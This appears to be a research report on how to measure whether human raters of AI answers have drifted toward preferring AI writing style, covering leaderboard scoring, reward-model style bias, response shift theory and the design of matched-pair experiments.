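# Measuring whether human raters' preferences have drifted toward the style of AI models

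## How human ratings are collected and why raters' standards may move

Human preference ratings are judgments about which of two or more AI answers is better. Companies that build chatbots collect them to train models toward answers that people approve of and to rank finished models against each other. Usually, a rater reads two answers to the same prompt (a comparison pair) and picks one. The rater may be a paid annotator, a volunteer voter or a peer reviewer.

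Ratings from different years are comparable only if raters judge by roughly the same standard throughout, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. A rater in early 2023 had read very little AI text, while a rater in late 2026 encounters it in emails, search results and reports, often without knowing, and may have come to like or dislike its style. Rater drift is a change over time in how the same kind of rater would judge the same answers. This report is about drift toward or away from the writing habits of AI models.

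### From votes to scores

Chatbot Arena is a free public website whose votes feed one of the most widely cited leaderboards. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor writes a prompt and gets two answers side by side, labeled "Model A" and "Model B", from models the platform chooses. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting, and has four options: prefer A, prefer B, call it a tie, or mark both answers as bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations have little chance to influence it. The first three options are relative judgments that compare the answers with each other, while "both are bad" is an absolute judgment against a standard in the voter's mind.

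The simplest leaderboard would list the share of votes that each model wins, but a model that happened to meet weak opponents would then look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley-Terry model, as *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains. This statistical model gives every AI model one strength score, *s*, and turns the gap between two scores into a probability:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((s_B − s_A)/400))

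Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning a vote. A 100-point lead raises the higher-scoring model's chance to 64%, and a 400-point lead gives it ten-to-one odds, or about 91%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded votes most likely. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers a version of the Arena for questions about images, presents this as a logistic regression in which each vote is a row of data, with +1 for the model in first position, −1 for the model in second position and 0 for all the others. The scores share a common scale only if chains of match-ups link every model to every other.

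The formula uses only the differences between models' scores. Adding 50 points to every model changes no prediction, so a score measures how a model compares with the others on the board, not how good its answers are on a fixed scale. The plain formula also has no term for why a voter chose A.

Raters cannot read every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers build a reward model, a program that predicts human approval. It takes a prompt and one answer and returns a score, *r*. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard form, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). This is the Bradley-Terry curve in different units, applied to single answers instead of whole models. Developers adjust the reward model until its predictions match the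 raters' choices as closely as possible, then adjust the chatbot until it writes answers with high scores. The chatbot can therefore pick up anything that raters consistently favoured, including things they didn't notice they were favouring.

### A style that ratings reward

Some of those things are matters of surface. Suppose someone asks how to stop a door from squeaking. A plain answer might run:

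Put a drop of oil on each hinge pin and swing the door a few times. If it still squeaks, take the pin out, wipe it clean and oil it again.

The same advice in model style:

> **🔧 Fixing a Squeaky Door**
>
> A squeaky door is a common issue, but it's easy to resolve!
>
> - **Lubricate:** Apply a drop of oil to each hinge pin, then swing the door a few times.
> - **Clean:** If the squeak persists, take the pin out, wipe it thoroughly and oil it again.
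>
> With these simple steps, your door will be whisper-quiet!

The second version is nearly twice as long and contains no extra instruction. Model style means surface habits such as length, headings, bullet lists, bold text, emoji and favoured words. Counting these reliably is a separate problem. The style weight is how much a given difference in style changes the chance that a rater picks an answer, with content held equal.

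It is fairly well established that the weight is often above zero. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) cites earlier figures showing that the longer answer wins 56–63% of the time in open preference datasets, though longer answers often contain more information. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one answer used list formatting, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. Because the answers in those pairs also differed in content, the researchers had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions with and without lists. On these more closely matched pairs, the automated judges favoured the list version 89.5% of the time. Reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of these cases, which suggests that people do like lists. But for jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time.

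Word choice has a smaller effect. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, imitated a commercial rating job by recruiting 400 people, mostly in Africa, to choose between pairs of scientific abstracts. The abstracts in each pair were matched in topic and length, but one had more of the words that Meta's Llama model uses far more often after its training on feedback. Raters chose that version 52.4% of the time, which is equivalent to about 17 points on the leaderboard scale. This result is based on the 4,039 ratings left after the researchers excluded nearly half the participants for inattention or haste, and the effect is about as small as such a study could detect.

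Small effects can grow in training, however. In an experiment from *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), researchers added artificial examples to a clean dataset so that 0.7% of the pairs favored bold text over identical plain text and 1.4% favored a list over the same content without one. A standard reward model trained on this data scored the bold version higher in 89.0% of tests and the list version higher in 92.5%. Real labels are noisier, so a reward model would presumably learn a real bias less reliably. Still, a shift of one or two percentage points in raters' choices could considerably affect a chatbot trained on their ratings.

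### The loop

Raters reward a style, developers train models that produce more of it, people read the output every day, and some of those people judge the next model, which completes a feedback loop. People who never use a chatbot can still encounter the style in other writing. *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (Scimex, 2026) summarises a study of more than 880,000 news articles, academic papers, Reddit stories and political speeches. The study found that variety of style dropped sharply around ChatGPT's release and kept falling where AI use was higher.

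Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, worked out where such a circle would lead. In their mathematical model, users pick among a system's outputs (by the Bradley-Terry rule, when there are two to choose from), developers retrain the system on the picks, and users' taste then moves a little toward what the retrained system produces:

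new taste = (1 − β) × old taste + β × average features of the new output

With β = 0.1, users' taste moves a tenth of the distance in each round. If developers train only on outputs that users picked, a kind of output with a large enough initial lead eventually becomes the only kind, and users' taste settles on it. Mixing a large enough share of fixed reference data into every round prevents this, and the system then reaches the same end state wherever it began.

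All of this depends on β, which Wei and colleagues assume rather than measure. They also allow only positive values of β, so users in the model can never tire of a style, although real raters can.

### Why style might gain or lose weight

Familiarity is the most obvious reason raters might come to prefer AI style. People tend to like things more as they see them more often, and text that follows an expected layout is easier to read. Morteza Dehghani, the University of Southern California professor who oversaw the study of 880,000 texts, told Axios in *AI is changing how we write and speak* that people "get used to this idealized, very predictable form of language" and that even people who don't use AI begin to write that way.

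Raters may also learn to treat the style as a sign of competence. A rater with twenty pairs to compare can't verify every claim, and Juzek and Ward suggest that raters who skim unfamiliar text may take certain words as a proxy for quality. If a rater has found that answers with tidy headings are mostly right, the headings become some evidence that an answer is right. This association should strengthen as models get more reliable, and relying on it may be reasonable.

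Raters' expectations of a good answer can also change. A reader who gets a summary and a list of next steps every day will notice when they are missing, and may mark down an answer that seemed complete in 2022. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports rising standards among people who judge AI answers. They could be asking for more substance or more polished presentation, but only a greater demand for presentation would count as an increase in style weight.

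Raters can also tire of stylistic flourishes they first liked, which would counter these effects. The experiment with scientific abstracts hints at this. Raters chose the variant rich in AI-favoured words only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% in the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed the pattern after the fact and say that it needs more data. They had already removed "delve" and other notorious words from the test, so their overall result applies to words that did not yet have a bad reputation.

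Readers may instead penalise a text because they think a machine wrote it. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), admissions officers gave lower scores to essays that they perceived as AI-written, even after adjustment for the essays' quality. Most people are bad at recognising AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites six experiments, with 4,600 participants, in which accuracy was 50–52%, close to chance. But Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, found that a majority vote of five heavy users misjudged only 1 of 300 articles. So the people who have had the most opportunity to get used to the style are also the best able to recognise and penalise it. The penalty should be weaker on a leaderboard, where everyone knows that both answers come from machines, and it can only have an effect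 there when one answer sounds more like a machine than the other.

Raters' standards may also move because a long, well-organised reply is no longer much evidence that somebody put effort into it. A rater who has absorbed this should give less weight to polish. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024) makes a similar point that judging a text by its vocabulary stops working once a machine can produce fluent prose in almost any style.

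Asking raters how their preferences have changed will not settle whether those preferences have drifted toward AI style. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers compared scientific texts with AI-improved versions. They favoured the AI versions most strongly on clarity and excitement, but also expressed generally negative attitudes toward AI writing.

### Chatbot words in human speech

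The best evidence that exposure to chatbots affects people at all comes from speech, where nobody can paste in a chatbot's text. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues published *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* in 2024 and have since extended the study to 737,083 hours of podcasts, filtered for unscripted conversation. For each word that ChatGPT favours, they built a comparison series from neutral words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. "Delve", "boast" and "meticulous" all rose above their comparison series after the release. "Delve" later fell below its original level, after the press and social media had drawn attention to it and OpenAI's newer models had largely stopped using it.

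The same team also ran an experiment, which better tests cause. After a short text chat with an AI that used particular words, participants' use of those words in later speech rose by 36 percentage points. When offered a choice between words, they picked the AI's word 63% of the time. Only 15 of 496 participants noticed anything about the AI's vocabulary.

A smaller study is less conclusive. In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) compared 22 million words of science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022. Of 20 AI-associated words, 14 became more common and 6 became less common, with a weighted average rise of about 23%. A group of 87 synonyms showed no clear overall change. Anderson and colleagues leave the cause open because many of the AI-associated words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT existed.

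These findings are only a reason to suspect a change of taste, because people can use a word without preferring it. A lecturer can pick up "meticulous" from hearing others use it and still mark down an essay that is full of it. The 63% figure comes closest to measuring a preference, but it concerns single words, minutes after exposure, and did not involve choosing between better and worse answers. Bold text and bullet points, which may matter more to ratings, have no counterpart in speech.

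### What a moving standard does to supervision

Suppose two models are frozen, so neither changes over the whole period. Their answers have the same content, but one writes plainly and the other in model style. In the first year voters split evenly and the rating gap is zero. Two years later voters pick the styled answers 60% of the time, and the Bradley-Terry formula puts the styled model 70 points ahead. A developer who takes that gap for a difference in quality will build the next model to resemble the styled one. If raters instead drift away from model style, a new model with better content could lose points for habits that raters rewarded two years earlier.

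When people supervise AI systems through human approval, a rising score shows improvement only if raters' standards stay the same, and the systems being rated may be changing those standards. The problem is probably worst where raters are least able to check the content, because there they have the most reason to rely on surface features. Retraining the reward model on new labels does not help, since those labels reflect the changed standards.

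A standard from outside the loop would help, and reference data serve as one in the mathematics of Wei and colleagues, but such standards are getting harder to find. Yakura and colleagues conclude that human language can no longer serve as an independent anchor for AI training because the models' habits have entered it. Some archives still hold judgments people made before chatbots became common, but no one can collect more.

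## Stating what would count as drift

Suppose answers in model style won 50% of their comparisons with plain answers in 2023 and win 62% in 2026. Raters may have come to like the style, but the styled answers may also have improved, or different people may be voting. Only a change in the raters themselves is rater drift, so a study has to state beforehand which quantity must change and what must stay constant.

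### A model of one choice

In a simple model, a rater gives each of two answers a value and picks the higher:

value = quality + w × style + noise

Quality is how good the content seems to the rater. Style is a measured amount of model style, such as the number of bullet points, and w is the style weight. Noise covers whatever varies from one reading to the next, such as haste or mood. Under the usual assumption about the shape of the noise, the chance that the rater picks answer A is

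P(A) = σ((quality gap + w × style gap) / noise level)

This is the Bradley-Terry formula with a term for style. If w is 0.4, the noise level is 1 and two answers have equal content, the one with an extra unit of style wins 60% of the time.

Nobody can observe the noise level directly. *Willingness-to-pay space and preference space* (2026), a paper on models of consumer choice, notes that choices reveal the weights only up to a common scale, which analysts usually set by fixing the noise level. Suppose raters become more consistent and the noise halves. An answer with one extra unit of style now wins 69% of the time, and an analyst who keeps the noise level at 1 will report that the style weight has doubled. But an answer one unit better in quality also wins more often, 88% of the time instead of 73%, and raters trade style against quality exactly as before. The ratio of the style weight to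 the quality weight is therefore a safer measure of drift than the style weight alone, provided the study has an independent measure of quality.

In some rating tasks, raters also judge whether an answer is good enough. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* models this with a threshold, and a voter rejects both answers if neither reaches it. The threshold doesn't affect which answer is judged better, so raters can become much harder to satisfy and still rank answers in the same order. This is roughly what happened on Chatbot Arena in 2024. More rejections don't prove that the threshold rose, because a voter who reads more closely will find more flaws and reject more answers at the same threshold.

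A higher threshold can still distort a win rate. If weak answers tend to come in pairs where style decides the choice, stricter voters will reject those pairs, and styled answers will win a smaller share of the remaining votes even though w hasn't changed. To avoid this, the Arena study suggests asking voters for both a forced choice and a separate judgment of acceptability on every pair.

Finally, the average preference can change even if no individual rater's does. Suppose one group of raters chooses styled answers 70% of the time and another chooses them 50% of the time. If the first group grows from 30% to 60% of the pool, the overall win rate rises from 56% to 62%. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* reports this kind of difference between raters, with some readers clearly favouring the human originals against the trend of the group.

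Raters' preferences have drifted toward model style if w has risen relative to the weight on quality, and away from it if w has fallen, with the kind of rater, the answers and the judging conditions held constant.

### How a win rate can rise without drift

The win rate of styled answers can rise because of changes in the prompts, the interface or the instructions, as well as changes in the raters, the outputs or the pool. People may ask more how-to questions, for which a numbered list is the better format. A website may start to display bold text where it used to show raw asterisks. A company may tell its annotators to reward "well-organised" answers. The last two changes do affect what raters choose, but the effect would disappear if the website or company restored the old conditions.

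Output change is probably the hardest of these to rule out, because models have improved so much. Take raters who ignore style completely and pick the more correct answer 80% of the time. In the early period, the styled answer is the more correct one in 50% of pairs, so its win rate is

0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50%

By the late period, better models write most of the styled answers, which are now the more correct ones in 70% of pairs:

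0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%

That is a lead of about 85 points on the leaderboard scale, and no rater has changed. A real change in raters could produce the same 62%. If the styled answer is still the more correct one in only half the pairs, a style weight that rises from zero to about 0.75 (with the noise level at 1) has the same effect on the total. The difference shows only when the analyst splits the pairs by which answer is more correct:

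| | Styled answer's win rate when it is more correct | Styled answer's win rate when it is less correct | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Late period, only the outputs changed | 80% | 20% | 62% |
| Late period, only the raters changed | 89% | 35% | 62% |

If both changes happen, the win rate reaches 73%. Each change alone adds 12 points, but together they add 23, so there is no unique way to divide the rise between them.

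Splitting the pairs works only as well as the analyst can judge correctness. Suppose the analyst identifies the more correct answer in 80% of pairs and gets it wrong in the rest. With the same unchanging raters, the win rate rises from 68% to 74% in the pairs marked "styled answer more correct" and from 32% to 42% in the other pairs. Raters appear to like the style more in both groups because the analyst's errors hide part of the improvement in the answers, and the analysis attributes that part to style. Any study that adjusts for quality with an imperfect measure is biased in this way toward finding drift whenever styled answers are getting better.

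### What each explanation predicts

Six methods can help separate these explanations. Researchers can estimate the style weight separately for each period, or follow votes on pairs of frozen models. They can compare human ratings with those of a frozen automated rater, or ask new raters to judge archived pairs again. They can compare cohorts, or follow a panel of the same raters over time. The table assumes that cohorts and panels judge stored answers.

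| What changed | Style terms by period | Unchanged models | Unchanged automated rater | Re-rated archives | Cohorts | Panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters' style weight rose | Style weight rises | Styled model gains | Only the human style weight rises | Styled answers win more than they first did | Later recruits favour style more | Individual raters move toward style |
| Styled answers got better | Style weight rises if quality is poorly measured | No change | Both raters favour styled answers more | No change | No gap | No change |
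| Different people rate | Style weight rises | Styled model gains | Only the human style weight rises | Styled answers win more, unless new raters match the old | Gap between cohorts | No change |
| Prompts suit the style better | Style weight may rise | Styled model may gain | Both may favour styled answers more | No change | No gap | No change |
| New interface or instructions | Jump at the date of the change | Jump at the same date | Jump for humans only | Change, unless the old conditions are restored | No gap under equal conditions | No change under equal conditions |
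| Threshold rose | Little change in forced choices | More rejections, similar winners | Humans reject more, the automated rater does not | More rejections, similar winners | Later recruits reject more | Individual raters reject more |
| Choices became more consistent | All weights rise | Favourites win by more | All human weights rise | Favourites win by more | Later recruits are more consistent | Test-retest agreement rises |

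A change in prompts can affect results even for frozen models, because they still receive new prompts. A change in raters' preferences and a change in who does the rating look the same in almost every comparison, and only a panel, which follows the same people over time, clearly separates the two. But panel members judge pairs repeatedly, which gives them practice that other raters lack. Cohort comparisons have trouble separating the effect of when a person joined from the effects of age and calendar year.

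No single method rules out every rival explanation, so a convincing case for drift needs at least two methods that fail in different ways. In health research, *Critical examination of current response shift methods* (Sébille, Lix and colleagues, 2021) reviewed eleven methods and similarly found none that was best in all situations.

### Whether the instrument still means the same

Before psychologists compare questionnaire scores between groups, they check for measurement invariance, which means that the questionnaire works the same way in both groups. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to people who rate AI answers. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable, so their ratings would measure different things under one label. Checking each annotator's consistency won't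 reveal the problem, because someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will still be consistent.

The same reasoning applies to groups of raters from different years. Invariance holds if a given pair of answers, shown under the same conditions, has the same chance of each verdict whether the rater is in the 2023 group or the 2026 group. Test-retest agreement can be high within each year even when verdicts differ greatly between the years.

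*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, a study of survey data, describes three levels of invariance. The lowest requires both groups to answer the same items. The next requires each item to be linked equally strongly to the underlying quality in both groups, so that a one-unit difference means the same in each. The highest also requires equal starting points, so that people with the same amount of the underlying quality give the same average answer. A change in style weight violates the middle level, and a change in threshold violates the highest.

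Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use a statistical model that makes the difference visible. In their data, raters judge social media comments on a ten-item scale for hate speech, and the log-odds of choosing one response category over the one below it is

comment's score − item's difficulty − rater's severity − category's threshold

A severe rater needs more evidence before calling a comment hateful. Severity applies equally to every comment, so it cancels out when the same rater compares two of them. A style weight doesn't cancel, because it raises the score of one answer in a pair more than the other. To capture drift in raters' style preferences, the model would need an interaction term between period and amount of style.

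Sachdeva and Boudol also give a reason not to rely on agreement between raters. Nine language models agreed well on the item about violence (0.758, where 1 is perfect agreement), but their response categories on that item did not fall in a sensible order. Raters who all drifted together would likewise still agree with one another.

### Response shift

For decades, health researchers have studied changes in people's standards under the name response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term to 1979, when participants in a training programme meant to reduce dogmatism rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although they called the programme beneficial in interviews. The researchers suspected that participants had learned to recognise their own dogmatism and were using a stricter standard.

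A later working definition has three parts:

- Recalibration is a change in a person's internal scale. Someone rates their back pain at 5 out of 10, then suffers the extreme pain of a kidney stone and rates the same back pain at 3.
- Reprioritization is a change in how much each component matters. After a disabling accident, friendships may count for more in a person's quality of life than physical ability does.
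- Reconceptualization is a change in what the thing being rated includes. After depression, a person may count exhaustion as part of mental health.

For AI answers, recalibration corresponds to a change in the rater's threshold, and reprioritization to a change in the weight the rater gives to style. Reconceptualization would occur if, for example, a rater came to regard a closing list of next steps as part of what an answer is.

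Vanier and colleagues define response shift as observed change that is not fully explained by change in the thing being measured. This is hard to establish in medicine because the patient's health changes along with the standard the patient judges it by. It is easier to study in raters of AI answers because a stored answer doesn't change. If judgments of that answer change, the remaining possible causes are the raters and the rating conditions, including the wording of the question, the order of the items and the effects of practice.

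The health studies suggest how large an effect to expect. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies, of which 130 detected some response shift. But the studies had tested 4,868 effects, and only 793 (16.3%) showed any shift. A study that tests dozens of effects will usually find at least one. Most median effects for recalibration were between 0.20 and 0.30 standard deviations, while those for the other two kinds of response shift rarely exceeded 0.15. If raters of AI answers resemble patients, their thresholds will move more than their style weights, and a study large enough to detect the threshold shift could miss the change in style weights.

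### Is drift a fault?

Researchers disagree about whether a change of standard is an error to remove. Sprangers, Sajobi and colleagues (2021) recount in *Response shift in results of patient-reported outcome measures* that the health field has long used one term, "response shift", for both bias and meaningful change. For example, a patient who adapts to an illness may be misreporting, or may really be living better than before. In 2010 Ubel, Peeters and Smith proposed abandoning the term because it mixed different sources of measurement error, and three replies defended it.

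A rise in the style weight could have at least three explanations. Exposure to AI writing may have corrupted raters' standards, so that they reward decoration they would reject on reflection. Their tastes may have changed legitimately, as tastes in prose always have. Or they may reasonably be treating good formatting as a sign of quality, because well-formatted answers now tend to come from better models.

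The choice model can separate inference from taste. Suppose a rater can check a fraction k of an answer's quality and guesses the rest from its style. Let b be the amount of quality that the rater expects from one unit of style, and t the rater's plain liking for it. Then

w = t + (1 − k) × b

With t = 0.1, b = 0.5 and k = 0.5, the style weight is 0.35. If styled answers become more reliable and b rises to 0.9, the weight rises to 0.55 with no change in taste. If the questions get harder instead, so that the rater can check only a fifth of the quality and k falls to 0.2, the weight rises from 0.35 to 0.50 with no change in taste or in beliefs about style.

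There is good evidence that people draw such inferences and drop them when they stop working. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models spread, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 lower bid did. Tailoring took effort, and it predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After they spread, tailoring no longer predicted this, and employers' willingness to pay for it fell sharply. This looks like a sensible response to a signal that had become easy to produce.

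Ratings alone cannot confirm such an interpretation. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) found that reviewers at ICLR, a machine learning conference, stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary between 2018 and 2025. This could mean that such vocabulary lost its value as a signal, but Zheng points out that a change in taste away from it would produce the same data. The timing also complicates the lost-signal explanation, because reviewers stopped rewarding elaborate vocabulary before its use rose sharply.

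Experiments can better distinguish legitimate taste from mistaken inference and corrupted standards. If researchers tell raters which answer is correct, any weight raters still give to style is mostly taste. Researchers can also measure how well style predicts correctness in the answers raters currently see. If raters rely on style more than that relationship justifies, their inference is mistaken. Researchers can also show raters their own verdicts, point out the role of formatting and let them revise. A preference that raters keep is plausibly a legitimate taste, while one that most raters withdraw looks like a corrupted standard.

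Some verdicts may not reflect a settled standard. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people often form a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, or answer only because someone asked. When the researchers removed the least consistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Those were judgments about values, and they expect steadier preferences where one answer is clearly better. But when two answers are nearly equal, raters may choose based on something noticeable, such as bold text. Low test-retest agreement on such pairs would suggest that raters had little settled preference that could drift.

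Whether to remove drift depends on what the ratings are for. Showing that models improved between 2023 and 2026 requires a fixed standard, even if the new taste is entirely legitimate. A company that wants to please today's users needs ratings that reflect their current taste, so the Arena study recommends reporting both a fixed-standard measure and a current one. Training is the most difficult case. Even if raters reasonably infer quality from style, that inference becomes unsafe when a developer trains on their ratings, because the resulting model produces the style whether or not the quality is present.

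### What to fix in advance

A study should name the expected direction of change for each style feature before anyone looks at the data. Familiarity may lead raters to give one feature more weight while fatigue leads them to give another less. Juzek and Ward's exception for "nuanced" is a hint of this. A single combined index could average the two changes to zero.

Researchers should also state the smallest effect that matters at the start. Two percentage points at equal content is a defensible choice, since biases of about that size can grow in training. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 52%, a study needs about 9,800 independent votes in each period, and more if each rater casts many of them. A study with roughly 4,000 ratings, the number Juzek and Ward analysed, repeated in a second year, could reliably detect only changes of about three points or more.

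Zheng applied strict rules for a positive claim. Each of 23 tests specified in advance had to pass a correction for multiple testing and have a 90% interval that excluded zero. Twelve tests met both conditions. Zheng also ran the same analysis on forty lists of random words. The effects for these lists centred on zero, and the effect for elaborate vocabulary lay outside their range. Seven other findings failed closer checks, including one that depended on a search meant to find numerical results but which matched the names of AI models. In place of random word lists, a study of formatting could test irrelevant features, such as whether an answer begins with a vowel.

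Rules for a negative result are rarer. Sprangers and colleagues admit that their field spent years insisting that response shift was real and may have become prone to confirmation bias. They now want researchers to ask "What study could disprove the hypothesis?" The clearest evidence against drift toward model style would come from a panel that judges stored pairs under constant conditions. If the interval for the change in the styled answers' win rate lies entirely between −2 and +2 points, the raters have not drifted by an amount that matters. An interval from −6 to +8 includes zero, but it only shows that the study was too small. It would also count against drift if the win rate rose in live votes but not when comparable raters judged the archived pairs again, or if preference for the decoy features rose by the same amount.

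## Choosing style features and building test pairs

A study of rater drift needs style features it can count. If it runs experiments, it also needs pairs of answers that differ only in style.

### What to count

Chatbot Arena's style analysis is a natural place to start. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, counted each answer's tokens (the word pieces that models process), headings, bold passages and lists. They measured the difference in length between answers A and B as a share of the total:

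length gap = (A − B) / (A + B)

The length score is the difference between two answers' token counts divided by their sum, so 20 extra tokens count for more in a short text. A 520-token answer scores 0.02 against a 500-token one, while a 40-token answer scores 0.33 against a 20-token one. Length had the largest effect on votes, and formatting had a much smaller effect.

The same formula works badly for counts that are often zero. If one response has no bold phrases, the gap is 1 whether the other has one or thirty. It is better to record separately whether a feature appears and how often.

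Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, later added the number of emoji and the tone of the answer, which a language model graded on five levels from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. The effect of tone therefore depends on the request, so a study should keep the mix of requests constant. It should also use the same version of the grading model throughout, because a change in grading could be mistaken for a change in raters' preferences.

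Favoured words and vocabulary variety are harder to define. Published studies disagree on whether the use of language models is associated with more or less varied vocabulary. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* found less varied vocabulary in passages that a model had improved, while *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026), which covers 44 years of papers from a conference on human-computer interaction, found a wider vocabulary after language models arrived. Longer texts also repeat more words, which affects measures of variety, so researchers should compare samples of equal length.

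Many features in a long list rise and fall together, so some are redundant. The study of scientific communication started with about 1,000 measures and kept one from each group that correlated above 0.7, which left 145. Dropping those with weak or unstable effects left 24. The remaining features still need checking against text that a model is known to have written. For example, one of the 24, the frequency of common function words such as "the" and "of", rose in published papers after ChatGPT's release but fell when a model rewrote older papers.

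### A style with a date

The models' own writing habits have changed quickly. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* tracked 17 words known as signs of AI writing. By 2024, eleven of them appeared more than twice as often as in 2021–2022, but by 2026 seven of those eleven appeared less often than in 2021–2022. Authors may have started to avoid the words, but newer models had also stopped using "delve" and "intricate", according to *Beyond Via* (2026).

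The change goes beyond single words. In a comparison of texts about health misinformation, *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) found that which generation a model belonged to predicted its style better than who developed it. Models from 2024 wrote formally and relied on abstract nouns, while those from 2026 were more direct and argumentative. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) found a similar pattern in Korean, although with only five models. Models from different developers still differ. A linguist quoted in the Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* found that ChatGPT wrote "glucose" where Gemini wrote "blood sugar".

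Suppose raters liked a set of words typical of AI models in 2024 and like them less in 2026. They may have moved away from model style, or they may have followed newer models that no longer use those words. To tell these apart, researchers need to define "model style" as the style of particular models at a particular date. They can collect answers to a fixed set of prompts from several named model versions, along with answers that people wrote before ChatGPT's release. A feature belongs to the style of 2024 if the 2024 models use it much more than those people did.

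It helps to build one such set for each end of the study period and score every pair against both. The weight on 2024 style then shows whether raters' taste for that style has changed, and the weight on 2026 style shows the same for the newer one. Comparing the weight 2024 raters give to 2024 style with the weight 2026 raters give to 2026 style would mix a change in raters with a change in the style being measured. The Korean study recommends publishing full word-frequency tables instead of finished word lists, so that others can derive new markers as models change.

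### Pairs that differ only in style

Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. An answer that explains its reasoning step by step is longer and may also be better, and counting tokens cannot separate the effect of length from the effect of quality. They call for randomised trials, which require matched pairs.

Formatting is the easiest feature to isolate. A short program can remove bold, headings and emoji from an answer without changing the rest of the text. Removing lists sometimes requires small changes in wording. Changing tone or vocabulary requires a full rewrite, usually by a language model, and these rewrites tend to introduce unrequested changes.

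Comparing a text with a model's rewrite of it can be misleading, because the model may change more than the feature being tested. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) demonstrates this with film reviews that began with a vowel. The researchers added typos to the reviews, then asked GPT-4o to change only the opening so that each review no longer began with a vowel. GPT-4o also fixed the typos. In one example, the reward model's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which wrongly suggests that opening with a vowel lowers the score. When GPT-4o rewrote the new version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites therefore correctly shows no effect.

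The method carries over to human raters. A model rewrites a plain answer in model style, then rewrites that version in plain style, and raters compare only the two rewrites. The correction works if the model makes the same incidental changes in both directions and those changes affect raters equally in either style. The first condition is doubtful for model style, because a model asked to polish an answer may add a useful tip, which it may then keep or remove when rewriting the answer in plain style. Even so, the correction can matter a lot. For several reward models, simple comparisons showed a much larger effect of length than paired rewrites did, and Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known bias toward length may be mostly an artefact of such comparisons.

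The two answers in each pair should appear in random order. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) showed every pair in both orders and found that expert annotators leaned toward the second answer, while language models leaned toward the first. This bias cancels out if the styled answer appears first as often as it appears second.

The instructions may also have made formatting count for more than usual, because Bharadwaj and colleagues asked their raters to pay close attention to "the content and formatting" of the answers. List formatting was linked considerably more strongly to human choices in their matched pairs than in ordinary training data, perhaps because a feature stands out when nothing else differs. Matched pairs therefore give a poor estimate of how much a style feature counts in everyday votes, but they can still show change over time if the pairs and the instructions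 stay the same.

### Words that raters recognise

The word-overuse experiment by Juzek and Ward built its matched pairs differently. They had two versions of Meta's Llama model, one without feedback training and one with it, continue the same 9,853 scientific abstracts. Each word's score was its percentage rise in frequency from the first version to the second, divided by 1,000. The feedback-trained version then wrote 500 abstracts from each of 50 sets of keywords. For each set, Juzek and Ward paired the abstract with the highest total score with the one with the lowest, and they kept the 30 pairs with the widest gaps and matching lengths. Keywords fix the topic of an abstract but not its findings, so the two abstracts in a pair could still differ in content.

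Juzek and Ward report a highly significant preference, 52.4% to 47.6%, for abstracts with more of the tested words. But their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each pair received about 135 of them. Their regression allows for differences between pairs and between raters, and its standard error implies a 95% interval of roughly 49% to 56%, which includes an even split. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence of a general preference for these words than the reported significance suggests. A repeat would gain more from extra pairs than from extra ratings of the same 30.

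Word-rich abstracts containing "nuanced" were the exception, winning only 46.6% of choices. Such pairs were likely to enter the study because a single "nuanced" adds 8.3 to an abstract's score, more than the average total of 7.2 for the word-rich versions. Judging by the reported averages, about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word, which is a small number from which to infer a pattern.

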